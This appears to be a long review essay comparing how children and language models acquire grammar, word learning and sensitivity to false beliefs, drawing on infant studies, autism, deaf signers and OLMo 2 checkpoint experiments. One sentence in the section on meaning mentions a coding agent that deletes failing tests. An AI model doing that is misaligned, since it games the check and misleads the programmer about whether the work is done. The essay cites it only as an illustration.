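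These ages make it unlikely that children need this skill to begin learning language. By the age at which Baldwin's infants could follow the speaker's focus of attention instead of their own, most children already communicate with words and have some grasp of word order. Simpler forms of gaze-following begin much earlier, in the first six months, and could still help children get started.

### Do infants who follow attention better learn more words?

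If following other people's attention helps infants learn words, those who are better at it should have larger vocabularies later. Çetinçelik and colleagues found 17 studies that tested this, and most reported such a link. In one, infants who followed gaze more at 6 months understood more words at 12 months and said more at 18, 21 and 24 months. In another, how well infants responded to joint attention at 14 months predicted their language at 24 months, even after the researchers allowed for general cognitive development, which might improve both skills.

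Stallworthy, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, give effect sizes from a sample of 741 infants. At 12 to 15 months, they measured how well infants responded to joint attention, by following an adult's look or point, and how often they initiated it, by directing an adult's attention themselves. The standardised coefficients for language at 24 months were as follows:

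| Joint attention at 12 to 15 months | Understanding language | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Responding | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Initiating | 0.18 | 0.15 |

A coefficient of 0.31 means that infants one standard deviation better at responding scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the language test, with the other measures in the model held constant. This moderate relationship leaves most of the differences between children unexplained. It may also not be typical of infants in general, because 515 of the 741 had an older sibling with autism, which made them more likely to be autistic themselves.

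Smaller studies sometimes find no direct link between joint attention and later language. *Joint attention and exogenous attention allocation during mother-infant interaction at 12 months* (Capelli, Grumi and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 infants and measured the share of their words at 24 months that were verbs and adjectives, which become more common as vocabulary grows. How often infants initiated joint attention at 12 months did not significantly predict this share (coefficient 0.089, p = 0.59). Infants who looked more towards a distracting voice had a lower share of verbs and adjectives, and this link was somewhat weaker in those who initiated joint attention often.

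A link between two abilities does not show that one produces the other. Parents who talk a lot may encourage both, for example. Chen Yu and colleagues proposed that vocabulary growth depends on how long an infant looks at an object, whether or not anyone looks at it with her. When they recorded parents and 9-month-olds playing together, the infants' sustained looking predicted later vocabulary with or without joint attention, but joint attention predicted it only when the infant also kept looking at the object. On this view, a parent's gaze helps mainly by keeping the child interested, and the child does not have to work out what the parent means. This account fits the evidence on vocabulary growth well, but it doesn't explain why children in Baldwin's experiment failed to learn from a voice on the phone even though they were looking at the object.

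Recordings of brain activity hint at a closer connection between words and other minds. An electrical response called the N400 grows stronger when a word does not fit what a person sees. In adults, it peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word. Forgács, Parise and colleagues (2026), in *The Intriguingly Social N400 of Preverbal Infants*, showed 14-month-olds films of familiar objects with right or wrong names. The response to wrong names was stronger when a woman in the film sat behind the object than when nobody was there, but her presence made no difference for right names. Forgács and colleagues suggest that infants may process a word's meaning partly as something another person intends. The evidence is thin. The researchers excluded nearly four in five of the infants they tested, mostly for eye movements, which left only 20 in each of the two experiments. The woman's presence may also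 simply have made infants pay closer attention, although that might be expected to change their response to right names too.

### Learning words without a helpful speaker

Children can also learn what a word refers to by noticing what is around each time they hear it. In a 2008 experiment, Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed 12- and 14-month-olds 30 slides in under four minutes. Each slide showed two unfamiliar objects, and the infants heard two unfamiliar words with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. But there were only six words and six objects in total, so each word came up 10 times with its own object and about twice with each of the others. When the infants later saw two objects and heard one word, they looked longer at the object that had appeared with it most often.

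The infants learned these names without anyone's gaze or gestures to follow. They pick out words from a stream of syllables in a similar way, but here they tracked how often a sound occurred with a sight. Homes are more complicated than the slides, since a kitchen contains hundreds of objects and people talk about things that are not there. Following a parent's gaze would narrow the candidates considerably, so infants probably use both gaze and co-occurrence in everyday life. The experiment shows only that infants can learn some names without reading a speaker's intentions.

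Weak joint attention is one of the defining signs of autism, so autistic children provide a test of whether joint attention is needed to learn a whole language rather than a handful of words. *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism* (Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron, 2023) reports that 50 to 60% of autistic children speak little or not at all at about age three. By six or seven, around 60 to 80% have developed language, often at levels close to typical or better. If children need joint attention to learn language, those who catch up should be the ones with more joint attention.

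Kissine and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of joint attention and language in autism. Twenty-eight linked joint attention with language beyond the earliest stages, 20 linked it only with the start of language, and 23 found no clear relationship or described children who learned to talk despite very little joint attention. The evidence from the 28 is limited. Half of them did not control for nonverbal intelligence, and 11 included children without a clear diagnosis of autism, who tend to have both better joint attention and better language. The reviewers found only two that unequivocally supported the idea that joint attention matters throughout language development. Several studies that found no link followed between 90 and 180 children, so small samples cannot explain all of these results. Kissine and colleagues conclude that joint attention makes autistic children more likely to start speaking,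 but that some reach advanced language without much of it.

These children may still follow other people's attention more than the tests suggest. Psychologists designed the tests for typical toddlers, and an older autistic child may share interests in other ways. Moll, Pueschel and colleagues (2021) also note in *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* that autism mainly impairs initiating joint attention, such as pointing things out to someone, whereas responding to it, such as looking where someone points, had the stronger link with language in Stallworthy and colleagues' data.

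### Languages from screens

Some autistic children learn a form of language that people around them rarely use in conversation. Kissine, Luffin and colleagues, in *Noncolloquial Arabic in Tunisian Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describe five autistic boys who spontaneously used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Tunisians almost never use it in everyday conversation, and typical children do not fully master it until late in their school years, but it is common in cartoons. A survey of 5,314 children in Kuwaiti kindergartens, *The use of formal language as a strong sign*, found that 0.46% used formal Arabic in daily conversation, and 86% of those children had an autism diagnosis.

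In *Screen language dominance*, Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt (2026) follow a girl they call Stella, who grew up in a Swedish-speaking family in rural Finland. From about two and a half she spoke almost only English, which she had learned from videos, and many of her phrases came from the cartoon "Peppa Pig". She adapted them to the situation, for instance to call her mother to join her on a trampoline. At five she switched to Swedish and refused to speak English. When the researchers tested her at nine, her core language score was 90 in English and 74 in Swedish, on scales where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. By then she had received years of weekly speech therapy in Swedish and no English lessons.

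Group comparisons are rare. Hindi and Meir (2025) asked 46 children in Israel, aged 4 to 12, to repeat English sentences of varying grammar. Fourteen were autistic children who had learned English from screens and similar sources, 12 were autistic children who had learned it from people, and 20 were typical children who had also learned it from people. The three groups did not differ in English grammar, although with so few children the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children* (Dolan, 2026) reports a larger study by David Gagnon and colleagues, based on interviews with the caregivers of 296 children. According to the caregivers, 38.7% of the autistic children named letters or numbers in a language absent from their surroundings, compared with 12% of the typical children, though this takes far less knowledge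 of a language than speaking it.

Kissine (2021) argues from cases like these that linguists should distinguish knowing a language from using it to communicate, since autistic people can know a language well and still have lifelong difficulty taking other people's perspectives. The cases are evidence against the claim that every child must learn grammar through conversation, but they are weaker evidence against a role for intention-reading. Stella's family spoke to her all day in Swedish, so English was not her only experience of language, and her siblings sometimes answered her in English once she had begun to use it. Cartoon characters also look, point and chase things as they talk, so a child can infer their goals even though they can't respond to her.

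Learning from written language alone would be a stricter test. Some autistic children have hyperlexia, an early and intense interest in letters and print, which they often learn without being taught. In their review, Kissine and colleagues found no clear evidence that this interest leads to spoken or signed language. A man known as Christopher learned many foreign languages mostly from written material, but he already had a first language. There is no documented case of a child learning a first language from text.

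### When children can answer questions about beliefs

Language may help children understand beliefs more than reading goals helps them learn language. In Wimmer and Perner's original experiment with the story of Maxi and the chocolate, none of the children aged 3 to 4 consistently pointed to the cupboard where he had left it. Among children aged 4 to 6, 57% did, and among those aged 6 to 9, 86% did. Children did better in later, simpler versions of the story. Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies in 2001 and estimated that children reach 50% correct at about 3 years and 8 months and 75% about a year later. The youngest scored well below 50% because they systematically pointed to where the chocolate really was rather than guessing.

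Children with better language pass false belief tests earlier. Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven in a 2007 meta-analysis. The average correlation between language ability and false belief scores was 0.43, so language accounted for about 18% of the differences in scores between children, or about 10% after allowing for age. Measures of general language predicted the scores better than the number of words a child understood. In the studies that tested the same children more than once, earlier language ability predicted later false belief scores more strongly than earlier false belief scores predicted later language ability.

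Astington and Jennifer Jenkins tested 59 three-year-olds three times over seven months. Children with better language at the start improved more on false belief tasks, but children who did better on those tasks at the start did not gain more in language. This makes it unlikely that the understanding these tasks measure drives language development. But something else, such as memory or the amount of conversation at home, could improve language first and the understanding of beliefs a few months later.

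### Does grammar help children think about beliefs?

Jill de Villiers and Peter de Villiers have proposed that children need a particular piece of grammar, the complement, to understand false beliefs. In "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", the complement is the clause after "thinks". It is false, since the chocolate is in the green cupboard, but the sentence as a whole is true. Few other sentences work like this. For example, "Maxi eats the chocolate in the kitchen" can be true only if there is chocolate in the kitchen. Mastering complements gives a child a way to represent something false as what somebody else thinks.

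Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg tested the idea in 2003 by training 60 preschoolers who had failed false belief tasks. One group practised sentences with complements, a second practised false belief stories, and a third practised relative clauses such as "the boy who has the hat", which are also complicated but don't involve beliefs. In the complement training, a character did one thing and said he had done another. The experimenter asked what he had said and corrected children who reported what he had done instead. This group improved at both complements and false belief tasks. The group that practised false belief stories improved at those but not at complements, and the third group improved only at relative clauses.

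Because the researchers assigned children to groups at random, the study is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. But the training used "said" rather than "thinks", and it repeatedly showed children someone whose words did not match the facts. The children may have learned that people can be wrong from the content of these examples rather than from the grammar.

Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello tried to separate these possibilities in the same year with 138 German three-year-olds. Some children talked about deceptive objects, such as a pen that looks like a flower, without using complement sentences. Others practised complement sentences without any deception. Both groups got better at understanding false beliefs. A group that got both kinds of training improved most, while children who saw the deceptive objects with hardly any talk about them did not improve. Both grammar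 and conversation about how things look to different people therefore seem to help.

German also provides evidence against the strongest version of the grammatical proposal. English speakers say that a mother wants her son to go to bed, but German speakers say that she wants "that he goes to bed", using the same construction that follows "thinks". Josef Perner and colleagues found that German children understand these sentences about wanting well before those about thinking. If complements were the only obstacle, children should master both at once, so something other than grammar makes beliefs harder to understand than desires.

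### Growing up with little language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, who often cannot sign fluently, so many of these children have little access to language in their early years. Deaf children of deaf parents usually learn to sign from birth. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effects of language from those of deafness.

In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a false belief task to 26 signing deaf children in Australia, aged 8 to 13, most of whom had learned to sign late. Only 35% passed, although hearing children usually pass by age 5. In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children in the United States, aged about 4 to 8. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents were considerably behind, even on tasks that needed very few words, which suggests that they had trouble understanding beliefs and not just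 the experimenter's questions. Vocabulary and the understanding of complements each predicted how well a child did.

A late signer has also missed years of conversations, jokes and explanations of why people did things, so it is hard to tell whether she lacks the grammar or the information. Deaf adults in Nicaragua offer some evidence, because they had decades of experience with other people but grew up with a sign language that was still developing.

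Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until special schools opened in the late 1970s. The first pupils developed a sign language among themselves, and younger children who joined later made it richer. In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared fewer than 20 signers from the older and younger groups. They used picture stories to avoid relying on signed questions, and had participants choose the ending that showed what a mistaken character would do. The older signers, then in their twenties, used few signs for thinking or knowing and mostly chose the wrong ending. The younger signers, mainly teenagers, used more of these signs and did better. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states, and their choices had improved.

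The sample is tiny, and nobody assigned people to learn the new signs. But social inexperience or immaturity can't easily explain the result, since the adults were older and more socially experienced than the teenagers who outperformed them. The result also shows that the ability can develop late, even in people who missed language in childhood.

Autistic people may use language to work out explicitly what others believe, which most people grasp more directly. In 1995, Francesca Happé estimated that a typical child with the vocabulary of an average 4-year-old had an even chance of passing two false belief tasks, while an autistic child needed the vocabulary of an average 9-year-old.

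### Adults who lose their grammar

Studies of people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, suggest that adults don't need language each time they reason about beliefs, even if it helps to build that ability. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man called SA who could understand many single words but could no longer produce sentences, or tell from word order who was doing what to whom. He still solved false belief tasks that the researchers had adapted to need little language. In 2006, Ian Apperly and colleagues reported on another patient with severely impaired grammar, PH, who could also work out what one person believed about another person's belief.

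Brain imaging also suggests that adults use largely different brain areas to process language and to think about other minds. In 2023, Cory Shain, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues analysed scans of 151 adults to test whether the brain's language areas also respond to other people's thoughts. These areas responded more strongly to written stories about false beliefs than to ones about things like outdated photographs, but the belief stories were also linguistically more demanding, which explained most of the difference. When people watched a silent animated film, the core language areas did not respond more strongly to scenes about what characters were thinking. Different areas, including one above and behind the right ear, are active when adults think about beliefs.

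These results are consistent with the studies of deaf signers, because SA and PH had decades of normal language before their injuries, and the adults in the scanner had decades of it too. The evidence from aphasia shows that people can think about a false belief without silently forming a sentence with "thinks that". They may still acquire the ability through such sentences, just as a person can learn arithmetic with her fingers and later do without them.

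Children read goals before they have grammar, and this helps them learn words, though some autistic children learn a lot of language with apparently little joint attention. Children reason explicitly about beliefs only after they have learned much of their grammar, and they learn to do so partly from language. The second finding is more encouraging for a learner that starts with text, because it means ordinary talk contains enough information about beliefs to change how people reason about them. However, all the people who benefited from that talk could already see others reach for things, search for them and look surprised.

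## In what order do language models acquire grammar and sensitivity to beliefs?

Infants respond to other people's goals before they know any grammar, and a language model has no such head start. One might therefore argue that it learns things in the wrong order:

1. Children can read intentions before they learn grammar.
2. Learning to use language with understanding depends on this ability.
3. A language model begins with the patterns of written language and has no earlier ability to read intentions.
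4. So it lacks the foundation for understanding what people mean.

The evidence from children supports the starting point for goals but not for beliefs. The claim that language depends on reading intentions is shakier, because some autistic children learn a lot of grammar with little joint attention. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) adds that blind children learn language largely without trouble, even though they cannot follow anyone's gaze. They can, however, still hear and feel what people around them are doing.

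Even if children need to understand intentions before they can learn language, another kind of learner might not. Children who can hear learn to speak before they read, but deaf signers can learn to read without speaking. A language model might learn grammar first and then use it to learn about people from the same text. If so, sensitivity to what people believe and want should appear later in training than grammar. If every learner must understand intentions first, a model should never develop that sensitivity, or should lose it when the wording changes.

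Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Researchers can test these in sequence to see whether grammar or sensitivity to beliefs appears first. The most useful models for this are the OLMo 2 family from Allen AI, whose training data is also public.

### David, Marta and the wine

Three studies from 2026 use the same test passages, which Sean Trott and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study. In one story, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David leaves it in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is gone, Marta moves it to the fridge. He comes home and wants to serve it. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model must supply the next word.

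There are 12 such stories with 16 versions each, or 192 passages. In half of them, David is out when Marta moves the wine, so he has a false belief about where it is, and in the other half he watches her move it and has a true one. Half the passages end with the explicit cue "thinks", and half with an implicit cue such as "looks for" or "goes to get", which does not mention his thoughts. The versions also vary the order in which the two places are mentioned, so a model cannot do well by always naming the first or last one it read.

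The researchers combine the probabilities of the two places into one score:

log-odds = log [p(garage) / p(fridge)]

The value is positive if the model favours the garage, which is correct when David missed the move, and negative if it favours the fridge, which is correct when he saw it. A model that always named the wine's real location would get every true belief passage right and every false belief passage wrong, scoring 50%. A model that always named the original location would also score 50%.

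### Forty-one open models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, with between 14 million and 32 billion parameters, on the passages. In 14 of them, the log-odds shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the object move. This is a modest standard, since a model can meet it and still favour the wrong place. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who took the test, each with a single passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

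Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a reliable difference once the researchers controlled for size. But size predicted scores only loosely. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat the 32-billion-parameter version, and seven other models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen.

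Trott and colleagues also asked whether the statistics of language could explain how people answer. They predicted people's answers from a model's log-odds, then checked whether the prediction improved when they also included whether the character had seen the move. It improved for every model they tested, so none of the models had captured everything that affects people's answers. The best model's log-odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

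People may therefore use something that text does not supply, such as experience of looking for things somebody has moved. But the models may also have failed to learn all they could from their text. Trott and colleagues thought closed models might well do better, but left them out because their developers disclose too little about how they were trained. Even the largest models here are much smaller than DeepSeek V4, and none is among the strongest of 2026. Their scores are therefore better evidence that text can teach some sensitivity to beliefs than that it cannot teach more.

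### Grammar comes first

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on the 192 passages and followed OLMo 2 through pretraining. They searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the passages, although the data probably contained similar stories. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

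According to an appendix, the version with 7 billion parameters passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test, within 25 billion tokens, but took at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the belief passages. The main text puts the two milestones at 0.05% and 12.5% of training and describes the second as taking "about 25 times longer". These figures are inconsistent, since 300 billion is 12 times 25 billion and 12.5% is 250 times 0.05%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but grammar comes first in all of them.

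Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, found a similar order in the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model learned grammar at around 10 billion tokens and began to write well-formed prose at about the same point. Its scores on school science, arithmetic word problems and everyday reasoning rose later. They were investigating why a model's activations come to predict activity in the left half of the brain better than in the right during training, and found that this happens as the model learns grammar.

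*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws a distinction that fits this pattern, between formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) and functional competence (the ability to use language to understand and do things in the world). The paper describes a large gap between the two in the models of its time, but argues that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

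Grammar and belief tests are hard to compare. A BLiMP sentence is a few words long, whereas the wine story takes a paragraph, so a model early in training may lose track of the wine before it gets to David's belief. But the researchers required a score of 80% for grammar and only an above-chance score for belief, and the model still reached the grammar threshold much sooner. It also kept its grammar, while its belief scores fluctuated and, on false belief passages, got worse as training continued.

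### What the word "thinks" does

The overall scores hide a strange pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the following accuracies for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining:

| Parameters | False belief, implicit | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, implicit | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
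| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

With an implicit cue, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always named the place where the object really was, much as three-year-olds do. The word "thinks" made it more likely to name the original place, whether or not the character had seen the move. The effect was stronger in the 13-billion-parameter model. With "thinks", that model named the original place 93.8% of the time when David had missed the move. But when he had watched Marta take the wine out of the garage, it still usually predicted that he thought the wine was in the garage. This model would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only the classic story, in which the character is absent during the move and the question asks what he thinks.

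The likely reason is that people often use "thinks" for a belief that is doubtful or wrong. If Marta knows that the wine is in the fridge and that David knows it too, she will probably tell a guest that David *knows* it is there, not that he *thinks* so. A system that predicts text can learn this pattern without working out what David saw. Linguists call the hint that the belief is false an anti-presupposition.

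Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found that people also chose the original place more often after "thinks". The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Ordinary exposure to language could therefore explain this human bias, even though it did not explain how strongly people respond to what the character has seen. The models have learned a real pattern in English, but in some of them it affects the answer more than the events of the story do.

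The implicit passages are better evidence that a model takes account of what David saw. Without the word "thinks" to influence it, the model with 32 billion parameters was right on 83.3% of false belief passages and 75.0% of true belief ones, which it could not have achieved by always naming the original place or always naming the new one. It did respond to the part of the story that establishes what David saw, though it may have relied on a phrase like "while David is gone" rather than on anything like a representation of his belief.

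Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether "thinks" caused the pattern by intervening on the model's activations. They ran a post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of passages that differed only in the cue. They subtracted the activations for the implicit passage from those for the explicit one to get a "think vector", a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the change of cue. To test the vector on the wine story, they built it from the other 11 stories, so it could not contain anything about wine or garages. They then added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed a passage.

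In the middle layers, adding the vector to an implicit passage worked much like adding the word "thinks". Accuracy went up when the character had a false belief and down when he had a true one. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effects, and it also improved accuracy on true belief passages that contained "thinks". Adding the vector to false belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model perform worse, which did not fit the pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that doubling the cue may disrupt the model.

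This is good evidence that the cue affects the model's answers in much the same way from story to story. But the vector may only push the model away from the wine's actual location, so the result is not evidence that the model represents David's belief.

### What post-training changes

Post-training may help. People reward those who cooperate in conversation and avoid those who don't, and Max van Duijn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that rewarding a model for helpful answers puts it under similar pressure to take other people's perspectives.

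Across the 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that versions with instruction tuning or reasoning training were more accurate overall than the pretrained ones. Instruction tuning reduced the deficit on implicit false belief passages, but reasoning training increased it and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs. However, the test scores only the next word, so reasoning models cannot write out their reasoning first. Their results may not show much about how they would handle the same story in normal use.

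Post-training improved the smaller OLMo 2 models most on false beliefs, but made the largest markedly worse on true ones. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found that it clearly helped the 13-billion-parameter model with implicit false beliefs, where the model cannot get the answer from the word "thinks", but did not remove the bias that the word causes. Trott and colleagues also tried asking post-trained models a direct question, which suits their training better than an unfinished sentence, but this raised their average only from 59.4% to 62%. In these models, post-training seems to adjust a sensitivity that pretraining has already produced, sometimes for the worse.

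### Does the model follow the story?

Before a model can work out what David missed, it has to represent that the wine moved from the garage to the fridge. A representation of the facts of a described scene is called a situation model. Rivière and colleagues tested for one by ending the stories with prompts about facts instead of beliefs, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". They ran these on checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to compare when it learned to track the facts and when it learned to track the characters' beliefs.

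The model's accuracy on where the object was at the start and end generally rose earlier than its accuracy on beliefs, and ended up higher. It also learned to name the person who had moved the object. One would expect this order if a model builds its predictions about beliefs on a representation of events.

But the representation had odd gaps. Throughout pretraining, when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, the model tended to name Marta instead of David. Different wording did not help. When the passage ended with what Marta thinks, the model favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine out of it. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had a false belief. A person who understood why David would look in the garage would know that he had left the wine there and that Marta remembered moving it. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a set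 of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

The timing also suggests that some of the model's apparent progress with false beliefs may come from a general shift towards answering with the original place. Late in pretraining, accuracy on implicit false belief passages suddenly rose, while accuracy on true belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell. In both cases the model had begun to favour the original place more often.

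Sensitivity to beliefs also took both a large model and a lot of text. Rivière and colleagues tested Pythia, an older family of models trained on 299 billion tokens, and found that even the 12-billion-parameter version performed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 did not perform above chance either, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Pythia's training stopped at about the point where the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began to score consistently above chance, so more text might have helped the larger Pythia models.

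### How much language does it take?

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. Mueller and colleagues put the total by age 13 at under 100 million. The table compares these word counts with the models' token counts, although a token is often only part of a word.

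| Learner | Language so far | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 3 | At most 30 to 40 million words | Speaks in sentences, usually fails false belief tasks |
| Child aged 13 | Under 100 million words | Has mastered the language |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Up to 25 billion tokens | Over 80% on BLiMP |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | At least 300 billion tokens | Above chance on beliefs |
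| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 299 billion tokens | At chance on beliefs |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 5 trillion tokens | Partly coherent, misled by "thinks" |

At Frank's highest rate, a child of four has heard 48 million words. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed over 6,000 times as many tokens to get above chance on a kind of test that children start to pass at about that age. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children, while Mueller and colleagues estimate five to six. Comparing the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2's 5 trillion tokens with 100 million words gives a factor of 50,000, which is between the two estimates.

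A model can learn a good deal of grammar from much less text than OLMo 2 received. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

The contest gives the models somewhat of an advantage over children. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note that most of the models they reviewed go through their data 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words of training text. Even so, the models generally do worse than people on grammar tests. Training them on the kind of speech that children hear does not reliably help, and one winning entry in the third round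 used none.

Children also see and touch what people talk about, so word counts understate the evidence they learn from. But adding images to models' training data has not yet closed the gap. The second BabyLM Challenge let entrants train on images as well as text, and none beat the organisers' baseline models.

Frank offers another clue to why children need so little. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, but a few years later she can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

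t^κ

where t is her age, which also stands for how much language she has heard. If every word she heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when her age doubled. In data from 1,841 children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling a typical child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of transcribed speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1, so they did not get better at learning words as they went along.

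This suggests a more modest version of the argument from order. Perhaps reading intentions makes language much faster to learn, rather than making it possible in the first place, because a child who can tell what a speaker means learns more from each sentence. Frank lists such inferences among the possible causes, along with better memory, faster processing and knowledge of grammar. He did not test which of them matters, and his data come from parents' reports of what their children say.

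### Beliefs come late in children too

Children, like OLMo 2, acquire grammar before they can reason explicitly about beliefs, so the wine story does not show that models learn about minds in the wrong order. OLMo 2 needed far more language than children do, however, and the result was more fragile.

The contrast with children is about goals, but none of the three studies traced sensitivity to goals through pretraining, and no other published study appears to have done so. The wine story states that David wants to put out the wine, so a model doesn't have to infer his goal.

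HellaSwag, one of the tests that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used, comes close to testing whether models are sensitive to people's goals. In it, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a description, such as what a woman does after sitting down at a piano. The correct answer is that she puts her fingers on the keys, and the wrong ones include eating a sandwich. A model could get this right by understanding that she probably wants to play, or merely by having learned that "piano" and "keys" go together. Scores on HellaSwag rose later than scores on grammar tests. This is weak evidence that models become sensitive to goals after they learn grammar, the reverse of the order in children.

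*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly tested models' understanding of speakers' intentions, but compared stages of training rather than checkpoints within pretraining. In one dialogue, someone asks a colleague leaving work on a Friday whether he is going to the gym. He could answer that he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke that assumes some familiarity. The researchers had 22 models explain what the speaker intends by each reply and why he might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers that GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved.

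Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored around 6 after pretraining alone, and larger ones generally did better. After training on human preferences, models generally scored 8 or more. Pretraining on text therefore teaches models something about why people say what they say. The later gain is harder to interpret, because this training also teaches models to write clear explanations, which may raise their scores without improving their understanding.

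Someone could fill the gap using existing OLMo 2 checkpoints. They could write stories in which an adult either refuses to hand over a toy or fumbles it, then test when in training the model begins to predict different endings. But a text-only model can hardly tell who is refusing whom until it has learned some grammar, because it learns about the scene only through sentences. Grammar would probably come first whether or not the model later became good at reading goals, so the order alone cannot show that the model lacks a foundation.

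## Can text alone carry meaning and intention?

A learner that acquires grammar first could still learn about people later, if its text contains what it needs. Some linguists, philosophers and computer scientists argue that no amount of text can contain this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

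The debate often conflates whether a model's words refer to things, so that "coconut" in its output is about coconuts, with whether a reader can work out from the words what the writer was trying to achieve. A plumber's new apprentice who has never heard of a basin wrench may still hand her the right tool, because he can see the nut she is trying to reach. He understands her purpose without knowing what the term refers to. By contrast, the coding agent that deletes the failing tests correctly identifies the tests the programmer is referring to, but does not serve her purpose.

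For alignment, we need to know whether a system trained on text alone can grasp people's purposes. An agent must also connect words with things well enough to act on the right ones, but it can do that whether or not philosophers would agree that its words refer to those things.

### Words defined by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, because she knows about the world and what people say about it. A person with no first language would look up one string of characters, find another, look those up, and never get to anything outside the dictionary. Readers of Chinese can interpret the symbols, but they supply the meaning themselves.

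Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight has something to connect the words "horse" and "stripes" to. It can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it sees. On this account, language can teach a learner most of its vocabulary, but those words depend on others learned by sight, which a text-only model lacks.

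Harnad was criticising programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped neural networks would connect symbols to the senses. A language model is a neural network, but it has no senses either. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that replacing symbols with lists of numbers does not help by itself, because the numbers still reflect only how words occur with other words.

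Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that these relations are a large part of meaning, because a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. For example, a student who knows that 7 is prime and 9 is not, and can explain why, has the concept of a prime number, and she could have learned it entirely from a book. They add that one can tell whether a model has such concepts only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective. Researchers have since examined these internal relations in models trained on board games and in models' knowledge of maps.

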